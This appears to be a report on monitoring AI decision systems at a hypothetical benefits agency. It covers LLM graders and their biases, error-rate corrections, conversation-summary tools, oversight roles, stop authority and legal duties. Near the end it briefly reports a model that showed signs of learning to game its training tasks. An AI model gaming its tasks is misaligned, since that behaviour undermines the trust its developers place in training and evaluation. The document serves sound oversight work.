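A language model can grade every decision or chatbot answer, which people cannot do. The agency gives the grader the user's question, the chatbot's answer, the rules that apply and a definition of an error, and asks for a verdict and a reason. Other graders pick the better of two answers, which is useful for choosing between two versions of a chatbot but does not show how often either is wrong.

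When language models check decisions, their most worrying weakness for monitoring is a tendency to approve. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, a model with those rates would be right about 91% of the time while missing three-quarters of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected about a sixth of the valid ones.

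Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 96% of 350 pairs that had an objectively correct choice. But a test with pairs cannot show whether a model tends to approve everything, because the model has to reject one answer in each pair. The agency should measure this tendency on its own cases.

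Raw agreement with people is a misleading measure of a grader. If 10% of the agency's refusals are wrong, a grader that approves every refusal agrees with caseworkers 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A grader that approves everything gets a kappa of zero. On a widely used set of human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that the model with the highest kappa agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. Results on one test are also a poor guide to results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on the preference set but 20th on the objective one.

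Some AI graders favour whichever answer comes first or second. When Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, the share of wins for the first position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts each time it repeated the test, so running a grader several times does not reveal this bias. An average can also hide the problem, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax-M2.7 leaned toward one position by only two points overall in that study, but in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) it changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a different test when the order was reversed.

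Studies disagree on whether an answer's length affects a model's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the two in any of their 21 models. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that harmless padding swayed even its stronger graders. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. The studies measured length bias differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

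Some AI graders favour their own output, although *Judging the Judges* found that this varies by model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming an answer's author can bias a grader in either direction. An AI grader should therefore work without seeing these labels, as human reviewers do. Hiding them won't remove every bias, though. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 kinds of bias and found that most were prone to many of them.

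Adding graders helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the estimated correlation between the errors of graders on the same panel ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 would mean a second vote adds nothing. A majority vote of the 14 models in the student-program study caught only 19% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four models objected raised this to 31%.

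### Correcting a grader's count

A biased grader can still help if caseworkers check a random sample of the same cases. Prediction-powered inference takes the error rate that the grader reports for all cases and adds the average difference between people and the grader in the sample:

**estimated error rate = grader's rate for all cases + (people's rate in the sample − grader's rate in the sample)**

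Suppose that after the faulty update the grader checks 12,000 refusals and marks 15% of them as wrong. Caseworkers independently re-decide 600 random refusals and find 126 errors, or 21%. The grader flags 84 of the same 600, or 14%, because it misses 52 real errors and wrongly flags 10 correct refusals. Its rate in the sample is therefore 7 points too low, and adding those 7 points to the original 15% gives an estimated error rate of 22%.

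The result is slightly higher than the caseworkers' 21% because the sample, judging by the grader's figures, happened to contain fewer errors than the rest. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the 600 caseworker decisions alone. Without the grader, caseworkers would have had to re-decide about 950 cases for the same precision.

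The gain can disappear when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the agency's decisions are wrong, and the grader checks every decision, catching 80% of the errors but also flagging 2% of the correct decisions. The combined estimate would have about a fifth more variance than an estimate from the caseworkers' sample alone. Chen and colleagues describe a version that avoids this loss in large samples by giving the grader's figures less weight when they are not informative enough.

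There is an older correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, that uses the shares of right and wrong decisions the grader flags:

**estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)**

In the example, the grader caught 59% of the wrongful refusals and flagged 2% of the others, so the older formula gives an estimate of about 23%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) because it still works when the human-checked sample has a different error rate from the cases under review. If the agency reused a sample from before the update, when 10% of refusals were wrong, prediction-powered inference would add only about two points to the share of refusals the grader flagged, giving 17%. The older formula would still give 23%, provided the grader was equally good at spotting the new errors.

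Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the sample comes from the same cases. The agency should use it with a fresh random sample, especially since a new fault may cause a kind of error the grader rarely catches. The sample also can't be too small, because corrections then become unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

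Lee and colleagues also compared the corrected estimates with using the same human effort to review a larger sample. On comparisons of chatbot answers, human review alone gave more precise estimates than any of the seven graders with correction, including Claude Opus 4.6. On an easier test, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help. By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions must be about 93% accurate to help when 10% of decisions are wrong, and about 98% accurate when 2% are. Whatever method the agency uses, it should report the margin of error. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results.

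### Summaries of conversations

Graders look for errors that somebody has defined in advance. To learn what else is happening in a chatbot's conversations, a provider can have a language model summarise them in bulk. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations.

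To protect privacy, the tool prompts the model to leave out identifying details, drops groups with too few users or conversations, and uses a model to check the final descriptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a privacy audit in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results. They could not identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

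An example run of 100,000 conversations in 2024 cost $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the tool put 94% in the right broad category. Anthropic has also used it to find patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as many accounts asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation.

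A benefits agency could use a tool that summarizes chatbot conversations to notice that many people have begun asking about a new rule for students. The summary would not show whether the chatbot's answers were right, so staff would have to check a random sample of them.

Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for rare events and cannot prove that something is absent. Its minimum group size removes isolated cases by design. Even a large sample may contain few examples of a rare problem. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analyzed, or about five. The tool also analyzes only what people type, so it can't show whether a claimant followed bad advice and lost money.

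The wording of the questions can lead to false findings. If analysts ask for a description of what went wrong in every conversation, the model will produce one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". It removed one set of results from a University of Oxford study because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading groups. It also warns that descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm.

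### What it costs to find an error

Suppose re-deciding a case takes one hour of a caseworker's time and costs $60. The agency's normal error rates give the following costs:

| Cases that caseworkers review | Errors per 100 cases | Cost per error found | Do these cases give an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | 2 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Random refusals | 10 | $600 | Yes, for refusals |
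| Half from the risky pile, half from the rest | About 10.5 | About $570 | Yes, after weighting |
| Refusals that an AI grader flags | About 77 | About $80 | No |

The last row assumes that the grader catches 60% of wrongful refusals and flags 2% of other refusals. Running the grader adds little to the cost. The models that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens (pieces of text) in April 2026, so if each file has 10,000 tokens, grading all 400 refusals a day costs at most about $20.

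Reviewing flagged cases is by far the cheapest way to find people the agency should pay, but it leaves out the 16 wrongful refusals a day that the grader misses. The agency still needs a random sample to estimate how many refusals the grader misses. It should not set a target for the sample's cost per error found, because each error costs more to find as the system improves.

Reviewing 100 random decisions a day would cost about $2.2 million a year. Reviewing 20 would cut the cost by 80%, but the signal from the faulty update would then take ten days instead of two to reach three standard deviations. If those 20 were all refusals, the cost would be the same but the signal would reach that level in about three days, so the agency should start by reviewing 20 random refusals a day and add a smaller sample of approvals.

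Checking takes much less time when reviewers can judge a case by reading it. For the student-program study, people spent an estimated 200 hours labelling 5,062 comments from five models and found 330 invalid comments, which works out to about 36 minutes per error.

### When re-deciding gives the wrong answer

Some rules require judgement, such as whether two people who share a flat live as a couple. If 2% of decisions are clearly wrong and competent caseworkers disagree about another 3%, the measured error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 5%, depending on who reviews them. The agency could then mistake a change of reviewers for a faulty update. It should have two people independently decide a share of the cases, and it should report disputed decisions separately from errors. Frequent disagreement on the same point is a reason to clarify the rule.

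Reviewers can repeat the system's mistakes even when they can't see its answers. If the software learned from caseworkers who misread a rule, reviewers trained the same way as those caseworkers will probably misread it too. An AI grader can also repeat a chatbot's mistakes if it uses the same model or follows the same mistaken instructions. To help catch these mistakes, the agency can have a lawyer or a caseworker from another office review some of the cases.

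If the software misreads a payslip and the review file contains only the resulting income figure, even a careful reviewer will reach the same wrong decision. Suppose 45 of the 60 extra wrongful refusals each day come from misread payslips. Reviewers who see only the extracted figures would measure a rise in the wrongful refusal rate from 2% to 2.75%, when the true rate is 5%. They need the original documents, and for part of the sample they should also contact the claimant or employer, because the payslip itself may be wrong.

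Re-deciding claims also can't cover those that were abandoned, because there is no decision to check, so the agency still needs the phone survey in its monitoring plan.

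## Who watches, and what authority they need

Samples and alarms help only if somebody looks at the results and can act on them. Rao and colleagues list who should do this as one of the field's open questions. One participant in their workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Sidhu and colleagues note that laws and standards usually give the main responsibility to the organisations that develop, supply or use a system. Inside those organisations, the job can go to people with very different knowledge, motives and powers.

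### Checking decisions and watching the system

Many organisations have a person approve each decision before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this person a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" steps in only for exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. Someone over the loop can cover far more decisions but is late to notice harm to an individual.

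*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its framework for human oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A clinical safety officer who looks for drift across many scans is doing systemic oversight. The framework adds compliance oversight, done for instance by an officer who can order retraining in response to patients' reports. One person can hold several of these roles, but each requires different information and authority. The radiologist needs the scan and the right to overrule the software, while the safety officer needs pooled results and a way to get the software changed.

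The benefits agency's faulty update shows why someone has to pool the results. Suppose 20 caseworkers review every refusal before it goes out and catch a fifth of the wrongful ones. On a normal day the software wrongly refuses 40 people, so each caseworker sees two of these cases and overrules one every two or three days. After the update it wrongly refuses 100 people a day, so each caseworker sees five and overrules one a day. Few people would notice such a change in their own work. Across the agency, however, overruled refusals rise from eight a day to 20, an increase of more than four standard deviations, so anyone counting them could spot the fault on the first day. The caseworkers would still miss 80 wrongful refusals a day.

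### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

The assumption that only a fifth of the errors are caught is plausible. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked each of 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about food aid. Thirty-one answered without help. The other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

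The researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one. Caseworkers without help got 38% of these right. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, although there were only four of these. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

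The chatbot still helped on average. By these figures, it would raise accuracy on such questions if more than about 36% of its suggestions were right. But an average gain can hide a monitoring problem, because caseworkers who follow a faulty chatbot all make the same mistake, so no colleague disagrees.

The results may not carry over exactly to the benefits agency. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and the researchers chose difficult questions. About 37% of the participants also failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because divided attention is probably closer to real working conditions.

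Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. This comparison probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

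People are less likely to object when objecting takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took more effort. If caseworkers can accept a refusal with one click but have to write a paragraph to overrule it, they will overrule fewer refusals than they should. The agency could ask for a short reason for either choice.

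What reviewers are shown also affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI was unsure about. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on claims the AI got right. On claims it got wrong, their accuracy hardly changed (61.5% without help and 64% with it). No other form of help in the study achieved both results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people instead saw the AI's two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but did not improve it by a statistically significant amount when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in that comparison because the researchers had selected questions where its confidence was low, which are the kind organisations often send to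 a person.

In debt cases, attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, a ruling for the creditor when the debtor has not responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 of these judgments and found that 4% should not have been granted because of defects and another 10% awarded too much money. People checking files quickly can therefore miss a lot even when no AI is misleading them.

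The researchers then had 66 law students review similar cases, half with an AI assistant that linked every recommendation to a passage or table in the file. The assistant raised average accuracy on each legal requirement from about 88% to 94% and cut review time by a quarter. Students sometimes followed its mistakes but caught most of them. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might do worse. The sample also contained few serious defects. Among 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected, students with the assistant rejected nine and students without it eight.

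Individual checks are therefore worth having if reviewers get time and can see the original evidence, but the agency shouldn't assume that these checks will reveal a fault in the software. It can find out how many errors its caseworkers catch by comparing their checked decisions with the blind sample. It should repeat this comparison because people's reliance on software changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits.

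### Six candidates for the job

Somebody still has to watch the system as a whole. The table gives the typical position of each candidate, and particular organisations will differ.

| Who | Access | Skill | Incentive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the system | Code, logs and version history | Knows the software best | To show that its work succeeded | Tests for faults it has already thought of |
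| Business unit that uses it | Case files, complaints and staff | Knows the rules and the customers | To meet targets for speed, savings or revenue | Mistakes a harmful change for success |
| Separate monitoring unit | Whatever its mandate guarantees | Statistics and casework, if it can hire for both | To find faults | Misses context, or finds faults that nobody fixes |
| Internal audit | Can usually demand any record | Good with controls, often weak on models | To satisfy the board | Visits once a year and checks that documents exist |
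| Vendor | The model, and problems at other customers | Strong on the model, weak on local cases | To keep the contract | Never learns which decisions were wrong |
| Outside reviewers | What the organisation releases | Varies, sometimes excellent | Reputation, public interest or the next contract | Arrive late and work from partial data |

The business unit should not judge its own system, because an office with a revenue target has little reason to ask whether a jump in revenue, like the one MiDAS brought Michigan's unemployment agency, comes from errors. The builders' tests may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the system. If they believed that averaging someone's annual income was a fair way to find hidden earnings, they would only test whether the software averaged correctly.

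No single party can see everything. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the developers who build on a model. A vendor might know that five customers reported the same problem last week, while each customer thinks it is the only one affected. Outside evaluators can be the most independent, but a participant in NIST's workshops complained that their work is often one-off.

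The benefits agency could divide the work. The software team should run the fast technical alarms, because it can repair a broken data feed within the hour. The claims department should lend experienced caseworkers to the blind review. A separate unit should choose the sample, calculate the error rate and decide whether to stop the software. Internal audit can check once a year that the unit is doing its job. The vendor's contract should require it to announce changes and report faults found elsewhere. Most importantly, the people who calculate the error rate should be separate from those whose results against targets look better when it is low.

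A small organisation may not be able to afford its own monitoring unit. It could share one with similar organisations, or give the role to someone from the office that handles appeals, who already sees wrong decisions and isn't responsible for the software.

### Who monitors in US hospitals

Hospitals are among the few deployers with national figures. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 checked all or most of them for accuracy, up from 62.6% a year earlier. The share checking all or most of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Only 58.1% monitored all or most of their models after deploying them.

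The American Hospital Association's survey for that year also shows that about a fifth of these hospitals monitored only some or a few of their models, and another 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored them. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, so a "don't know" suggests no one is clearly responsible for the work. Three-quarters of the hospitals held several bodies accountable for evaluating the models, and a quarter named four. Several bodies can bring in more knowledge, but each can also assume another is watching. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

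Hospitals seem to put more effort into approving AI tools than into monitoring them. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that nearly all health systems now have a committee and a validation process for new AI tools, but it raises the question of who checks a tool 18 months later. The committee may never see AI features that a vendor switches on in software the hospital already uses.

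The amount of AI to monitor is also growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, on average for about nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. The share using generative AI more than doubled in a year to 77%, and 85% of those hospitals used tools from third-party developers. A hospital may therefore have nine kinds of tool to monitor, several of them built by companies that control access to the model.

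The hospitals reported all these answers themselves. A hospital that reviews a dashboard once a year and one that re-decides cases every week can both say they monitor, so the surveys do not show how quickly either would notice a fault.

### What real authority consists of

Some people who recognised the faults in Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system could not stop the decisions. Australian aged-care assessors cannot override the funding algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. In their framework, an overseer must have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible at the time.

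US banks have long had separate units to check the models they use for lending and trading. In guidance issued in 2011, regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, understand the model and can get it changed. They said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Separating reviewers from developers improves their incentives but isn't enough, because reviewers also need influence, which has to come from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

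**Monitoring needs a named owner.** EU law requires every company that sells medicines there to have a qualified person responsible for drug safety, so regulators know whom to call. That person must be available at all times and have enough authority to influence the company's safety system. At the benefits agency, a named owner would prevent four committees from each waiting for another to act. The owner also needs a deputy, because a fault can start while the owner is on holiday.

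**Written triggers.** Drug trials show the value of agreeing on limits before anyone knows the results. In December 2006 an independent safety board recommended ending a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, which had about 15,000 participants. Of those taking the drug, 82 had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The gap was about 2.7 standard deviations from what would be expected if the drug made no difference, and it had crossed a limit the board had set in advance. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day. The board could only advise, but a company would find it hard to ignore an independent body's advice to stop.

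In Toyota's car factories, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. A pull therefore usually causes little disruption, even if the worker was wrong about the defect.

The benefits agency also needs small stops. Rolling the software back to last month's version costs almost nothing if the old version still follows the law. Otherwise, the agency can keep paying the claims that the software approves and send only the refusals to caseworkers. After the faulty update, that would mean 460 cases a day. At an hour and $60 each, reviewing them would cost $27,600 a day and take about 58 caseworkers working full time. An agency without that many to spare would have to delay some refusals or limit the stop to the most affected group. It should work this out beforehand so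 that it has a stop it can actually use.

These measures depend on stop authority, a named person's right to suspend a system or roll it back without needing its operators' agreement. If the monitoring unit had to persuade a committee that meets once a month, the average wait would be 15 days, during which the faulty update would wrongly refuse 900 extra people. If the unit's head could act on the same day, it would wrongly refuse at most 60.

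The unit's head also needs direct access to the records. If the unit has to ask the software team for data, it will get what that team considers relevant, when the team has time. Reviewers need hours reserved for monitoring. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a caseworker with such a target will drop monitoring first in a busy week.

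Staff who raise alarms need protection even when the alarms turn out to be false. Some false alarms are inevitable even when everyone follows the rules, so a manager who marks staff down for them is punishing people for doing their job, and will soon receive fewer alarms, true or false. Caseworkers should also be able to write to the monitoring unit without going through their manager, and get a written answer.

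Evidence from banking, medicine and car making consists mostly of rules and individual cases, because companies do not randomly assign the authority to stop a process and compare the results. This evidence is more useful for designing these powers than for estimating how many errors they would prevent.

### How separate units fail

A separate unit can be formally independent and still miss a serious fault. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose on its trades, with the approval of the bank's model review group. The bank's inquiry later found that the review group had probably hurried under pressure from the office and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. Staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied figures into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made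 the market look half as volatile as it was. The office lost more than $6 billion that year, though the model was only one of the causes.

The reviewers could have found the spreadsheet error by recalculating a few results. The case is more a reason to give a unit time and have it work from original data than a reason not to have one.

Lack of local knowledge is harder to fix. An analyst who doesn't know that seasonal workers apply every January may report a fault that any caseworker could explain, and after a few such reports people will stop listening. The agency can second caseworkers and engineers to the unit for two years at a time, but someone who expects to return to the software team may hesitate to embarrass it. A mix of permanent and seconded staff seems a reasonable compromise.

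The unit can also end up producing paperwork instead of finding faults. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Others mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it. If the agency judges the unit by how many reports it writes, the unit will focus on writing reports. The agency would learn more by asking which faults the unit found before outsiders did, how long they had lasted, and what changed as a result.

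### Incentives, cost and staff

Rao and colleagues found several reasons why organisations monitor less than they might. Participants said that vendors have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that AI companies want to move fast even where mistakes are serious. Few organisations gain by publishing their incidents, and doing so can reveal trade secrets or cause legal trouble.

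Workshop participants said comprehensive monitoring was costly, especially when people have to review the results or when AI agents carry out long tasks. They also found it hard to hire experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Another complained that months can pass before a new hire starts or a simple field study gets approval. These are opinions, supported by some of the literature, and do not show how common each problem is.

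For the benefits agency, the cost looks manageable. Re-deciding 20 refusals a day at $60 each costs $438,000 a year. If a unit head and an analyst cost $150,000 each, the total is $738,000, or about one dollar for each of the 730,000 claims. If the unit ended one fault like the faulty update 30 days sooner each year, it would prevent 1,800 wrongful refusals, at about $410 each. The random sample would also uncover about two ordinary wrongful refusals a day, which the agency could correct.

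A smaller agency would pay much more per claim, because the sample size needed to detect a given rise in the error rate hardly depends on the number of claims. With the same unit and 200 claims a day, it would pay about ten dollars a claim.

### What the law requires

Some of the main European duties are not yet binding. The EU's AI Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed the date. US federal agencies already have monitoring duties, while guidance for US banks is not legally binding.

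| Rule | Whom it concerns | What it asks for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; suspension if the system presents a risk | The same |
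| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | A plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life | The same |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Continuing monitoring, trained human oversight and a route of appeal | Agencies had until April 3, 2026 |
| Model-risk guidance | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Validation, continuing monitoring and effective challenge | April 2026, replacing the 2011 version |

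Articles 14 and 26 together come close to giving overseers the authority to stop a system. The provider has to build in a way to interrupt it, and the deployer has to assign people with the authority to oversee it. However, neither article specifies whom these people report to or sets an error rate at which they should act. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Awareness alone may not help much, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell how accurate their chatbot was.

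The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. Its rules for high-impact AI cover systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as whether they get a government service. A federal agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memo's minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo does not bind state agencies, so it would not cover a system like Michigan's.

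The new bank guidance does not cover generative AI and AI agents, which regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but may not cover a chatbot that tells customers whether they qualify for a loan.

### A role description for the benefits agency

The agency should write the role description before launch, while nobody yet knows who would be embarrassed by stopping the system. The description below uses the limits from the agency's monitoring plan.

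| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Post | Head of decision monitoring, full time, with a named deputy who has the same powers |
| Reports to | The chief executive, with a private meeting with the board's audit committee every three months |
| Staff | One analyst, and enough seconded caseworkers to re-decide 20 random refusals a day and a smaller sample of approvals |
| Access | Every decision record, original document, complaint and version log, without asking the software team |
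| Regular work | Reads the alarms daily, counts overruled refusals, and reports the error rate each month with its margin of error |
| Must roll back the latest release | If refusals exceed 22% on two days running and nobody has found a harmless cause |
| Must suspend automated refusals | If the random samples put wrongful refusals above 4% of decisions |
| May suspend | Whenever the head has good reason to suspect serious harm, even if no limit has been crossed |
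| Restarting | Needs the head's agreement; the chief executive can overrule the head only in writing, with reasons sent to the board |
| Protection | Pay does not depend on savings or speed, honest false alarms do not count against staff, and only the board can dismiss the head |
| Caseworkers' reports | Any caseworker can write to the head directly and gets an answer within five working days |
| Check on the unit | Internal audit re-decides some of its cases every year and follows up what happened to its findings |

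The two-day rollback rule would catch the faulty update in 2.6 days on average. If the daily refusal rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the rule would cause a needless rollback about once every five years. With a standard deviation of two points, random variation would trigger a rollback about every 46 days, so the agency has to base the 22% threshold on its own records and revise it when they change.

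## Responding to an alarm and testing the monitoring

The benefits agency's head of decision monitoring must roll back the latest release if refusals exceed 22% for two days and nobody finds a harmless cause. The cause may well be harmless, such as a broken counter or a wave of ineligible applicants. Before launch, the agency should write down each step of its response and set a time limit for it, because the faulty update wrongly refuses another 60 people every day that staff spend deciding what to do.

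### Confirming the signal

Staff should first check the count, because a database error may have recorded some refusals twice without affecting any claimant. If the count is right, staff can run the previous day's 2,000 claims through both the old and new versions of the software. Suppose the new version refuses 460 claims, 60 of which the old one would have approved. At an hour per file, three caseworkers can read 20 of those 60 in a day. If most of the 20 people look eligible, the new version is probably at fault. If most do not, it may have corrected an old mistake.

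If both versions refuse the same people, staff should look at the data feeds and at who is applying. The comparison has to start from the original documents, or both versions will work from the same misread payslip.

The greater danger at this stage is dismissing a real fault. An agency with 300 charts gets nearly 300 false alarms a year. If five real faults each set off one alarm, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 98% of the time. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments, the practice tasks it uses to train its models. The flawed tasks stayed in use longer as a result, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The benefits agency could require a written explanation for every dismissal and have a second person check a few dismissals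 each month.

### Choosing between watching and stopping

The severity of a fault depends on how many people it affects each day, how badly it hurts them and whether the agency can undo the harm. Sixty late letters a day matter less than two people a day losing money they need for medicine. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying AI incidents, so each organisation has to write its own scale. The benefits agency's could look like this:

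| What staff know | What they do | Time limit | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm has sounded, but nobody has confirmed a wrong decision | Watch, and look for the cause | Explain it by the end of the next working day | Monitoring unit |
| Wrong decisions are confined to one group | Caseworkers decide that group's refusals | Within 24 hours | Claims department |
| Refusals have exceeded 22% for two days, with no harmless cause | Roll back the latest release | The same day | Chief executive and software team |
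| Random samples put wrongful refusals above 4% of decisions, or a serious fault has no safe older version | Stop automated refusals | Within four hours | Chief executive, board and, where the law requires it, the regulator |

If a time limit passes without an answer, the agency should take the action in the next row. Otherwise an alarm that nobody can explain could stay in the first row for months.

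The agency can work out how sure it needs to be before acting. An action is worthwhile when:

**chance that the fault is real × harm prevented per day > cost of acting for a day**

Suppose the agency values the harm from one wrongful refusal at $1,000. A day's delay in responding to the faulty update then costs $60,000. A needless one-day stop costs $24,000, because caseworkers have to decide the usual 400 refusals at $60 each. A needless rollback might cost $3,000 in engineers' time and lost improvements.

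| Action | Cost of a needless day | Worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide the refusals of one group, normally 40 a day | $2,400 | 4%, if the fault affects only that group |
| Roll back | $3,000 | 5% |
| Stop all automated refusals | $24,000 | 43% |

The last column accounts for the 60 additional refusals that caseworkers would have to decide if the fault were real. It assumes they make as many mistakes as the software normally does, so stopping prevents only the errors caused by the fault.

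On these figures, the agency should roll back on a modest suspicion but wait for stronger evidence before it stops all automated refusals. These thresholds depend heavily on the value the agency assigns to the harm from a wrongful refusal. If wrongful refusals often lead to eviction and the agency values the harm from each at $5,000, stopping is worthwhile at a probability of just 8%.

### Rolling back and restarting

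Engineers can limit the damage from a fault before they understand it. In the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues classified by hand, code bugs caused 21.5% of the failures, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers on call favoured quick measures such as rollback. AI services at Microsoft also took longer to repair than others, so waiting for a proper fix would have prolonged the damage.

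A rollback can destroy evidence, so the agency should first save the faulty version, its settings and its logs. It can keep that version on a separate server that receives no real claims. The agency should also check the old version before restoring it, because it may not reflect recent changes in the law.

The conditions for restarting should be in writing too. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its tasks. It changed the training environments before resuming from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to all its production training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and returned those to use only after repairing them. The benefits agency could similarly require an update to pass a test on the claims it got wrong before releasing it again.

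### Releasing updates in stages

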